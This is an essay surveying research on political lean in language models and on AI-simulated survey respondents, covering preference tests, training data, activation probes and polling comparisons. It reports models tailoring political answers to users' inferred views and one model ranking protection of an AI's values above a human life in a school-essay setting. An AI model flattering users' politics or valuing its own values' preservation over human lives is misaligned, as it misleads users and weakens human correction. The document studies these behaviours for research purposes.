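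All six systems adapted to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave the same answers to every kind of user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. This is fairly good evidence that the systems have stable positions on questions with strong scientific or moral consensus, but a set of such positions falls well short of a worldview.

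After a conversation about abortion, Grok also adapted its answer on gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned, to the user's apparent politics. This behavior can change between versions. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok's average position stayed about the same, so a conventional bias score wouldn't have shown the change.

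Researchers at Princeton came closer to ordinary use by recruiting real people. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last four days before the midterms. They asked each question four times, two of them with ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations switched on and two with it switched off. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood or whom to vote for, and others asked about the administration in office or election news from the area. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

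ChatGPT's answers vary even within the same setting, so a difference between the two settings means little by itself. The researchers therefore subtracted the average difference between answers in the same setting from the average difference between answers in different settings. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale of partisan slant. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side.

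That is a small effect, and the team calls its analysis preliminary. It is far smaller than the effects of explicit partisan cues, possibly because many of the questions ask for facts about candidates, not opinions, some people may never have discussed politics with ChatGPT, and the model can often still see a user's full name and approximate location with memory off. Some individual differences were large. One Democrat in Michigan received a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it on. But the two language models used as judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

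### Coherent values from paired choices

The evidence so far concerns single answers, and a model might adjust many of those to please people while still ranking the things it is asked about in a stable order. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this kind in *Utility Engineering*, arguing that large models have coherent value systems that become more coherent as models grow.

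They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or a national carbon tax. They then gave 23 models forced choices between two of these, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. If a model always picked A, whatever it stood for, its answers cancelled out and they counted it as indifferent between the two.

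From these choices, they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Since choices vary from run to run, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns its argument into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a carbon tax has a mean of 1.0, a tariff has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference in means is 0.8, the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the carbon tax 84 times in 100. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices.

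Coherence here means only that preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if the model has a definite attitude to every pair, including indifference. They are transitive if a model that prefers the carbon tax to rent control, and rent control to the tariff, also prefers the carbon tax to the tariff. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples violated transitivity by forming a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. The rankings were similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, or placed them among unrelated software logs.

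None of this requires the values to be political, or even unusual. For example, almost everyone prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact, and including many such easy comparisons makes it easier for a model's preferences to be transitive. The researchers tested politics separately, using 150 American policy proposals, and found that most models ranked them similarly and fell on the left of a political map. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians on that map, so it shows the models' positions relative to Llama's simulations of politicians such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

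The most widely quoted results are the exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. To find how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life, they set the two utilities equal and solved for N. If a is 1 for both countries, b is 0 for the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan, N is about 10, close to the rate they reported for GPT-4o. Because of the logarithm, small differences in b change the rate substantially. If b were 2.8 for Japan, N would be about 16.

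GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues allowed it to answer "no preference", which suggests that forcing a choice creates some of the preference being measured. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such rankings affect how well models perform. They replicated the coherent rankings in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of choices held out from the fitting, and 92 per cent for policies alone. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time.

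This counts heavily against treating the utilities as goals that drive a model's behaviour. It is a weaker objection to saying that the model has a worldview, which requires only that it express the same positions across settings. To meet that requirement, a model's rankings would have to hold when the task changes.

### The same choice in an essay, a news article and a video

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They kept the paired choices but made them part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth version had no task, as in the original experiments. The prompt never told the model to be a different person. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared every pair among 50 outcomes in each setting.

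The broad order hardly changed. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, so models that preferred curing Alzheimer's disease to owing money did so both in a school essay and on Reddit. The order was less stable within particular subjects, where an average of 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. It was least stable in questions about animals, human lives and the model's own survival. In a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

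The exchange rates varied most. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that treated one outcome as worth two of another in a news article might treat it as worth nearly five in a video script. The typical difference between any two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The 2.47 can't serve as a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure, because Trhlik and colleagues define the rate as one utility divided by the other, whereas Mazeika and colleagues solved for a number of lives.

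Even so, the reply is effective against precise claims about a model's values. In a related experiment, models compared countries on traits such as beauty or "vibes", and changing the task affected their choices much more than rewording the prompt or changing the temperature. For one Llama model, a change of task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons between settings, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrases. The version with no task wasn't a neutral average either. All five models rated Global North countries more favourably in that version than they did on average across the settings, and rated Global South countries more favourably in the video script.

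The stable part of these rankings consists largely of judgements that people of most political persuasions share, such as that nuclear war is worse than debt. The 50 outcomes included no contested domestic policies like abortion or gun control, so the experiment does not show how stable a model's ranking of those would be across tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also do not try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. The models may have been accommodating the readers each task implies, such as a teacher for a school essay or other Reddit users for a Reddit post.

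## Evidence from training and from inside the models

Most of the evidence so far consists of what models answer, write or choose, all of which can change with the prompt. Researchers can also look for the origin of a default stance in the training text, or in the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt.

### Partisan training text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on text of different political leanings to see whether the models' positions would move. They assembled six collections of similar size, one from news outlets and one from Reddit for each of the left, centre and right. They trained a separate copy of each model further on each collection, then tested the copies on the Political Compass propositions. Because RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, they had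 it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

Training on left-wing text generally moved the models towards left-wing and libertarian positions, and right-wing text moved them the other way. In the largest shift, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, with Reddit text changing that score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more text didn't make the models' positions extreme.

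The copies of each model differed only in their extra training text, so that text must have caused the differences between them. This is better evidence of causation than anyone has for current commercial systems, though the models are tiny by today's standards. The extra text also affected a task unrelated to questionnaires. When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, the two left-wing copies scored about 90 per cent on hate speech against Black people, and the right-wing copies scored 88 to 89 per cent. The right-wing copies did slightly better on hate speech against white people. Familiarity with each side's vocabulary might explain such small gaps as well as a political position would.

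Researchers can examine a model's ordinary training text only if its developers publish it. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families with no training datasets in common. They analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

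| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

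Two checks suggest that these ratios are not inflated, even though model judges sometimes mistake neutral text for left-wing text. On news articles that people had already labelled, the two models correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-wing articles but only 59 per cent of the left-wing ones, and they often called the rest neutral. A separate count of news outlets by their known leaning, which needed no model judge, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning news in the three pre-training datasets it covered.

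Ceron and colleagues then measured the balance of opinion on eight policy areas. If S documents support a policy and O documents oppose it, the dataset's stance is:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. The researchers compared these figures with the models' answers to the voting-advice statements from their 2024 study. The correlation averaged 0.88. For OLMo, it was already above 0.9 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. The datasets and most of the models favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, and both generally had only a weak stance on law and order. OLMo's post-training text contained less political content than its pre-training text, but that content was more one-sided and leaned in the same direction.

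We would expect such correlations if models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text, but each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy area. The pre-training datasets also closely resemble one another (an average correlation of 0.96), so OLMo's answers would probably fit Falcon's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown that changing the text would change the model, though the experiment with RoBERTa and GPT-2 makes this plausible, at least for large changes.

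### Parties whose language is harder to predict

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided questions altogether. They gave models texts by political parties and measured how well the models predicted each next token. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens, where P(t) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn, it is:

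perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸. Dividing the 8 by the number of tokens gives 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

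Lerner and Yvon tested the base and post-trained versions of five models on manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, covering 37 languages. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their manifestos, from 0 for the least predictable to 4 for the most. A model that predicted all five equally well would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, conservatives 2.4 to 3.1, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.4 to 0.8.

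The difficulty of predicting a party's language does not rise or fall steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the social democrats, 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, but 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members without a group. Post-training hardly changed which parties were harder to predict, so the pattern almost certainly comes from pre-training.

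Vocabulary, names, formality and the amount of similar text in training all affect perplexity, so a high value does not by itself show that a model disagrees with a text. A technical speech about fishing quotas may have a high perplexity even if the model would endorse every proposal in it. A model may also predict nearly every word of a common phrase such as "Immigrants are taking our jobs" and still reject the claim when asked about it.

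A model's unfamiliarity with a party's language may still affect simulated data. The post-trained models generally produced worse translations of European Parliament speeches from parties whose language they predicted badly. A model might also imitate those parties' voters badly, though Lerner and Yvon didn't test this.

### Finding a political direction in the network

A network's activations, its temporary internal numbers, can contain political information that never appears in its answers. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found that three open models represent similar political perspectives with similar activations. They used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a property of a text, such as its author's party, from the activations.

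Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, built such a probe for the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model, one at a time. Each of the model's 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. Tam saved the activations for the last token of each tweet at every layer, together with the author's party.

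She then fitted a direction at each layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds one weight w for each of the 4,096 numbers h, plus a constant b, so that the result separates the two parties as well as possible:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

p(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If the probe used only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of 0, the score would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2, and the probability would be 0.77. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it makes the probe's answer more Republican.

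To test the prediction, Tam scored tweets that she had left out of the fitting. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one in 93.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 53 to 70 per cent in the first five layers. When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right for 64.4 per cent of the tweets. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the activations contain more partisan information than the model uses when it names a party.

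Tam also tested whether the information affects what the model writes, which a successful prediction doesn't show. She gave the model the beginnings of 150 sentences and shifted the activations along the direction during writing, by 15 to 30 per cent of their overall size. After a shift to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system. After a shift to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and invented a quotation from a Republican congressman. But it opposed repealing Obamacare whether the shift was to the left or the right. When Tam removed the direction, some completions became neutral, but the one about Medicare for All was conservative and the one about Obamacare leaned left.

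One direction therefore doesn't capture all the politics in the model. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies separate directions for several political dimensions, which may describe the activations better than a single left-right direction. Tam also concludes that the model adjusts its output to the politics it infers in a user. Her experiment doesn't test this, because she changed the activations directly and never varied the user.

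### Representing many perspectives or holding one

A partisan direction in a network shows that the model represents a political difference, and shifting the activations along it shows that this difference can affect the model's writing. Neither result shows which way the model leans by default, because a good simulator of voters would need such a direction even if it had no lean.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined how a model's internal activations change when it is told to take a political side. They ran 9,493 common words through Llama 3.1 8B with no instructions and with instructions to answer as a helpful AI assistant, a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. In each of these four conditions, they used the activations for pairs of opposite words to build 33 scales, including one from good to bad and one from liberal to conservative. For the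 good–bad scale, they averaged the differences between the words in ten such pairs.

With no instructions, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad scale (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end also tended to be closer to the good end (0.75). The correlation was about as strong in the opposite direction under the conservative persona (0.79). Other associations also changed. For example, "hard", as opposed to "soft", was linked to "good" under the conservative persona but not under the liberal one.

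The changes were similar in all eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested. They also resembled the differences between two simple word models that the researchers trained, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (average correlation 0.64). A one-sentence persona prompt thus seems to activate a whole set of associations that the model learned from one side's text, not just a few opinions. This supports the hopeful view that a single model contains many groups' perspectives, although a model that resembles partisan media does not necessarily resemble voters.

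Llama 3.1 8B's default stance looks different from either persona. Without a persona, "liberal" and "good" were unrelated inside the model, yet it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, so a general preference for whatever counts as liberal can't easily explain its lean. The lean does appear in the model's activations for particular claims. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe to recognise true statements using only uncontroversial facts, then applied it to contested claims. With no persona, the probe gave the claims that liberals usually endorse a median 86 per cent probability of being true. Under the conservative persona, the median for the same claims fell well below 50 per cent.

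A model could have many such claim-by-claim leanings without having a worldview.

### What post-training changes

Post-training is a plausible cause of the left lean, partly because one of OpenAI's early post-trained models resembled liberals while the company's base models resembled moderates. Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it.

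Social scientists compared base and post-trained models in 2025, using six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In one experiment, they gave the models 450 combinations of a persona, a group, and an attitude to that group (like, dislike or neither), and asked for the persona's opinion. The base models' replies matched the stated attitude nearly 80 per cent of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the post-trained models' replies. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9 per cent of the post-trained models' replies. When the personas and groups were political parties, however, base and post-trained models hardly differed in how often they gave an opinion or kept to the stated attitude.

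In the other experiment, the models took on the profiles of 1,322 real survey respondents and wrote four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Compared with the respondents' own words, the base models' words were too negative and the post-trained models' words too positive. Post-training made the words less like the respondents' in extremity, but more like them in how often they mentioned social groups.

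Both the real respondents and the base models described Republicans in more negative and extreme terms than Democrats. Post-training greatly reduced this gap, but should have widened it if it mainly made the models hostile to the right. A habit of speaking politely about everyone would explain the result better, though a model with that habit could still take left-wing positions on policy. The researchers also had to word the prompts differently for base and post-trained models, which may account for part of the difference.

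In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found similar evenness in open-ended writing. She gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of 84 sentences. The base model took sides, but not always the same one. It completed a sentence on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege" and called Medicare for All a disaster. The post-trained model described the issues and listed arguments for both sides. Its internal scores along the partisan direction also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.235 for the base model.

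Tam takes this to mean that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes. The balanced text is stronger evidence for this than the scores are. Tam notes that because she fitted the direction to the post-trained model, the base model's scores on it may have no political meaning. The post-trained model's scores are also hard to interpret, because nearly all of them fell on the Republican side even though its text was neutral.

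She also suggests that the left lean in earlier research may come from questionnaires that forbid a balanced answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kozlowski and colleagues still report a liberal tendency when they put contested claims to the same post-trained model in a format that didn't restrict its answers. Many of their claims were about topics such as climate change and election fraud, where it would be strange to reply by listing arguments for both sides. Both results could be right if the model is balanced about policies but takes a position on facts.

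### Facts, data or raters

Part of a model's lean might therefore be a by-product of accuracy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which developers use to score text during post-training so that people don't have to rate every response. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic, and compared their scores.

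Three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. Left-leaning raters could explain this, but the lean might also have come from the base models the reward models were built on. The researchers therefore trained new reward models without any preference ratings. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopaedic and everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

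Very little of the factual data was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean for one of the four datasets, so style may explain that case, but the cause remains unknown for the other three.

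The models may lean left because left-leaning statements are true more often and a model trained to recognise truth picks this up, but the pattern across topics only partly fits this explanation. The models favoured the left on renewable energy, where scientific evidence bears on the argument, but also on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the lean was weak or reversed. Economists have not settled those questions in the right's favour, or the value of unions in the left's. Many of the statements express values, so they are neither true nor false.

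Two other possible explanations don't require the left to be correct more often. If most articles that sound factual and well sourced in a base model's training text also lean left, further training on facts could strengthen both qualities together. GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more careful.

The experiment shows that a left lean can arise without human raters, but not that raters have no influence. The lean could also come from the example answers in OLMo's post-training text, which involve no ratings. To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of one base model on ratings from left-wing and right-wing people and compare them with copies trained on different example answers.

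A political lean that comes from facts can be as much of a problem for simulated data as one that comes from raters. Even when Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a conservative Republican, it rarely denied that climate change is real. Some real Republicans do deny it, so a silicon sample built on such answers could underestimate how many do.

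## Simulated respondents compared with real survey respondents

Researchers can check a silicon sample of Republicans against real Republicans, because real Republicans have already answered many of the same questions in surveys. These comparisons show how large the errors in simulated data are, which groups they affect, and whether they lean the same way as the model's default stance.

### How the comparison works

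Most studies build the silicon sample from the profiles of people who have already answered a survey, then ask the model the same questions. A survey of 1,500 people gives 1,500 simulated respondents with the same mix of traits, so the mix can't explain a difference between the real and simulated answers.

The easiest comparison is between toplines, the percentages for the whole sample. It is also the most likely to miss errors, because errors for different groups can cancel out. In this invented example, half the sample are Republicans, half are Democrats, and the question is whether they support a policy.

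| | Support among Republicans | Support among Democrats | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Flattened simulation | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Exaggerated simulation | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Both simulations match the overall survey result exactly but are off by 20 percentage points for each party. Researchers therefore also compare subgroups and check how opinions vary with traits such as age when party and income are held constant. The strictest test compares each simulated answer with the answer given by the real person whose profile was used.

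The usual summary of the error on a question is the mean absolute error. For a question with K answer options, it is:

error = (1 / K) × Σ |simulated percentage − human percentage|

Suppose 40 per cent of people approve of a president, 55 per cent disapprove and 5 per cent don't know, while the simulation gives 37, 61 and 2 per cent. The simulated figures are off by 3, 6 and 3 points, so the average error is 4 points. But disapproval leads approval by 24 points in the simulation instead of 15, an error of 9 points.

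These comparisons also assume that real people answered the human surveys. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit organisation that polls Americans, calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day that pay $1 each, could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. The same scheme would earn about $22 a month on Pew's own panel, where each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average. If a benchmark contains many automated answers, a silicon sample may look more accurate than it is, because AI will have produced part of both datasets.

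### Algorithmic fidelity and its first large rebuttal

Argyle, Busby and colleagues made the founding case for silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2023), which introduced the term algorithmic fidelity. They argued that a model has no single bias, and that a suitable persona prompt can bring out each group's opinions. They gave GPT-3, a base model, profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had it predict each person's vote for president. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of research on silicon samples, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 for the elections from 2012 to 2020, but the method failed for independents.

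Most Americans who call themselves Republicans vote Republican, so a rule predicting that everyone votes for their own party would also score very well. The rule makes no prediction for independents, and the simulation also failed on them. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that GPT-3 had learned anything beyond party loyalty. Argyle and colleagues also had the simulated respondents list words describing political groups, which such a rule can't do.

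The same summary describes later studies with favourable results. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 could reproduce group opinions from a group's overall demographic make-up, without individual profiles, although this failed for some subgroups and on sensitive topics. Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to build digital twins of 1,052 Americans from long interviews. On a general social survey, the twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.85, a measure that adjusts for how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers when asked again two weeks later, a twin that matches 68 per cent of their answers scores 0.85. The result is strong, but a researcher has to interview every person first, and the interviews gave the twins no advantage in economic games.

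*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) was the first large rebuttal. The researchers gave ChatGPT the profiles of 2016 and 2020 ANES respondents and asked it for "feeling thermometer" scores, which rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average scores were often close to the human ones, but the simulated scores varied less. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* quotes the study's conclusion that ChatGPT is "not reliable for statistical inference".

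Social scientists often care more about what goes with warm or cold feelings than about the average. They use regression to estimate, for example, how much warmer older people feel towards the police than younger people of the same party and income. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the simulated and human data, 48 per cent of the simulated estimates differed significantly from the human ones. In about a third of these cases the sign was reversed, so a researcher would have concluded, for example, that older people felt colder when they felt warmer.

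Small changes in the prompt's wording also altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The study's *Supporting Information* describes how the researchers arrived at their prompt by trial and error. ChatGPT often refused to answer when they simply told it to imagine being a certain person, and an instruction to use "only knowledge about politics that they would have" helped to prevent refusals. Another team could reasonably have chosen different wording and obtained different data. Researchers could avoid changes over time by keeping a copy of a downloadable model, but the results would still depend on the wording.

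### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than current models, so the tests by Verasight, an American survey company, are a useful update. Verasight sells human survey data and would lose business if simulated respondents worked well, but its reports include results that favour simulation, and it has published the full prompt and all the questions from its most recent test.

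For the first test in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) wrote personas for language models based on 1,500 people whom Verasight had surveyed. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the human percentages for approval of Donald Trump and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 points. Even the best model, GPT-4o-mini, overstated disapproval of Trump and hardly ever answered "don't know", whereas about 3 per cent of people did. It also simulated approval of Trump for about a fifth of the people who disapproved of him. On limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, it wrongly predicted which side had more support.

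Verasight's third test, which Morris and Leff describe in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, covered health care, education, technology and everyday life as well as politics. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on behalf of 2,000 people, with an average error of 14.5 points. Researchers from other organisations had submitted questions, so Verasight is less likely to have chosen only questions on which simulation would fail. The company excluded questions that allow several answers from its main analysis because the simulated answers to them were so bad.

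In the fourth test, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the best simulation they could, which they called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 people from US Census Bureau records, which contain age, race, education, income and location but no political information. They used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to fill in each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then received each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions, for example a 65 per cent chance of approving of Trump, 30 per cent of disapproving and 5 per cent of not knowing. They then weighted the simulated people to match the population and added up the probabilities.

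The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions. The table shows a selection.

| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Which party would you vote for in Congress? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance? | 2.1 |
| Should immigration be easier for high-skilled workers? | 4.1 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of taxpayers' money? | 4.6 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
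| Should all undocumented immigrants be deported, whatever their record? | 9.2 |
| Would you consider a candidate from a new party? | 10.1 |
| Should Congress cut taxes, social spending or the deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

Chance alone would give a real poll of 1,000 people an average error of about 1 point if 40 per cent approved, 55 per cent disapproved and 5 per cent didn't know. THESEUS used no real respondents, and its error on Trump's approval was only about twice that.

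Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each answer follows from party loyalty. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 per cent of the variation in presidential approval and voting intentions. A simpler statistical model using those three traits might therefore have done as well as GPT-5.4 on the two questions where THESEUS did best. The design also helped, because the human percentages came from the same interviews that supplied the political traits, and the researchers weighted the simulated people to match the political make-up of the interviewees.

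The model's lack of information about recent events explains only part of the error. The operations in Iran and Venezuela were both recent, but the error on Iran was about a third as large. On Iran, respondents judged something the Trump administration did, which a person's party largely predicts, while on Venezuela they reported how much they had heard. Party loyalty doesn't explain everything either. The error on deportation was 9.2 points, even though the issue sharply divides the parties and pollsters often ask about it. This may be because the question specified that people would be deported regardless of their record or how long they had lived in the country, and support for deportation in general is a poor guide to support for this version.

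The simulation's "don't know" answers also depend partly on the researchers' prompt, which told GPT-5.4 to expect them from 2 to 5 per cent of people on well-known questions and from 18 to 35 per cent on obscure ones. A pollster with a new question would have to guess which range applies.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic survey data with the results of 14 Senate races, a benchmark that Verasight did not collect itself. On the margin between the two main parties, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. (This measure gives extra weight to large misses.) The gap is modest and comes from only 14 races. Polling averages are also a demanding comparison, because an average of several polls is usually more accurate than one poll.

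### What larger samples and better models change

Simulated respondents are cheap, so a researcher might hope to compensate for poor answers with a larger sample. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The reason is that the error has two parts:

total error² ≈ bias² + sampling error²

On an evenly split question, increasing a random sample from 500 to 5,000 respondents reduces the typical sampling error from 2.2 points to 0.7. Simulating more people doesn't reduce the bias, because every added respondent comes from the same model and the same kind of prompt. If a simulated population is 10 points too favourable to tariffs, a larger sample will still overstate support by about 10 points.

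Giving the model more information had mixed effects. In its second test, Verasight switched to GPT-5, also gave it each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs, and told it to reason before answering. The estimate of voting intentions improved, the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and answers on immigration remained far off. In THESEUS, a briefing on current news made most answers worse. GPT-5.4 treated the briefing's description of national opinion as an instruction for each individual, so the simulated people became more alike.

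Reasoning step by step through a person's profile helped the most, reducing the average error in THESEUS from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Using a newer or larger model made less difference. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version performed about equally well, and combining GPT with Claude left the overall error almost unchanged. Morris and colleagues think this is a sign that models from different companies share biases. Errors in the profiles given to both models could also explain it.

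They estimate that about 3.6 of the 6.6 points came from filling in people's political traits and about 3.0 from the language model. This split is approximate because the 3.6 points are the average error in the traits themselves, and an error in someone's party doesn't produce an equally large error about Venezuela. The errors can also partly cancel out.

Another improvement used the model's knowledge of the country as a whole. Morris and colleagues asked it directly what percentage of Americans would choose each answer, then moved the simulated people's answers halfway towards that estimate. If p is a person's original probability of giving an answer, the new probability is:

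p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln(p / (1 − p)) + d)))

The number d is the same for everyone. Suppose two simulated people would approve of a policy with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60, for an average of 0.40, and the model's estimate for the country is 0.50. The target is 0.45. A d of about 0.25 raises the two probabilities to 0.24 and 0.66, which brings the average to the target while preserving a difference between the two people.

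This helped especially on difficult questions about recent events. It also combines the two ways of asking about a group's opinions, emulation and estimation. If most of the improvement comes from the direct estimate, a researcher who wants only the overall result may not need to simulate a thousand people.

The method isn't independent of human surveys either. Verasight estimates that the 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on its panel.

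### Exaggerated and flattened groups

The Pew Research Center tested whether AI-generated data can reproduce high-quality opinion polls and published the results on 30 September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers appear nearly universal.

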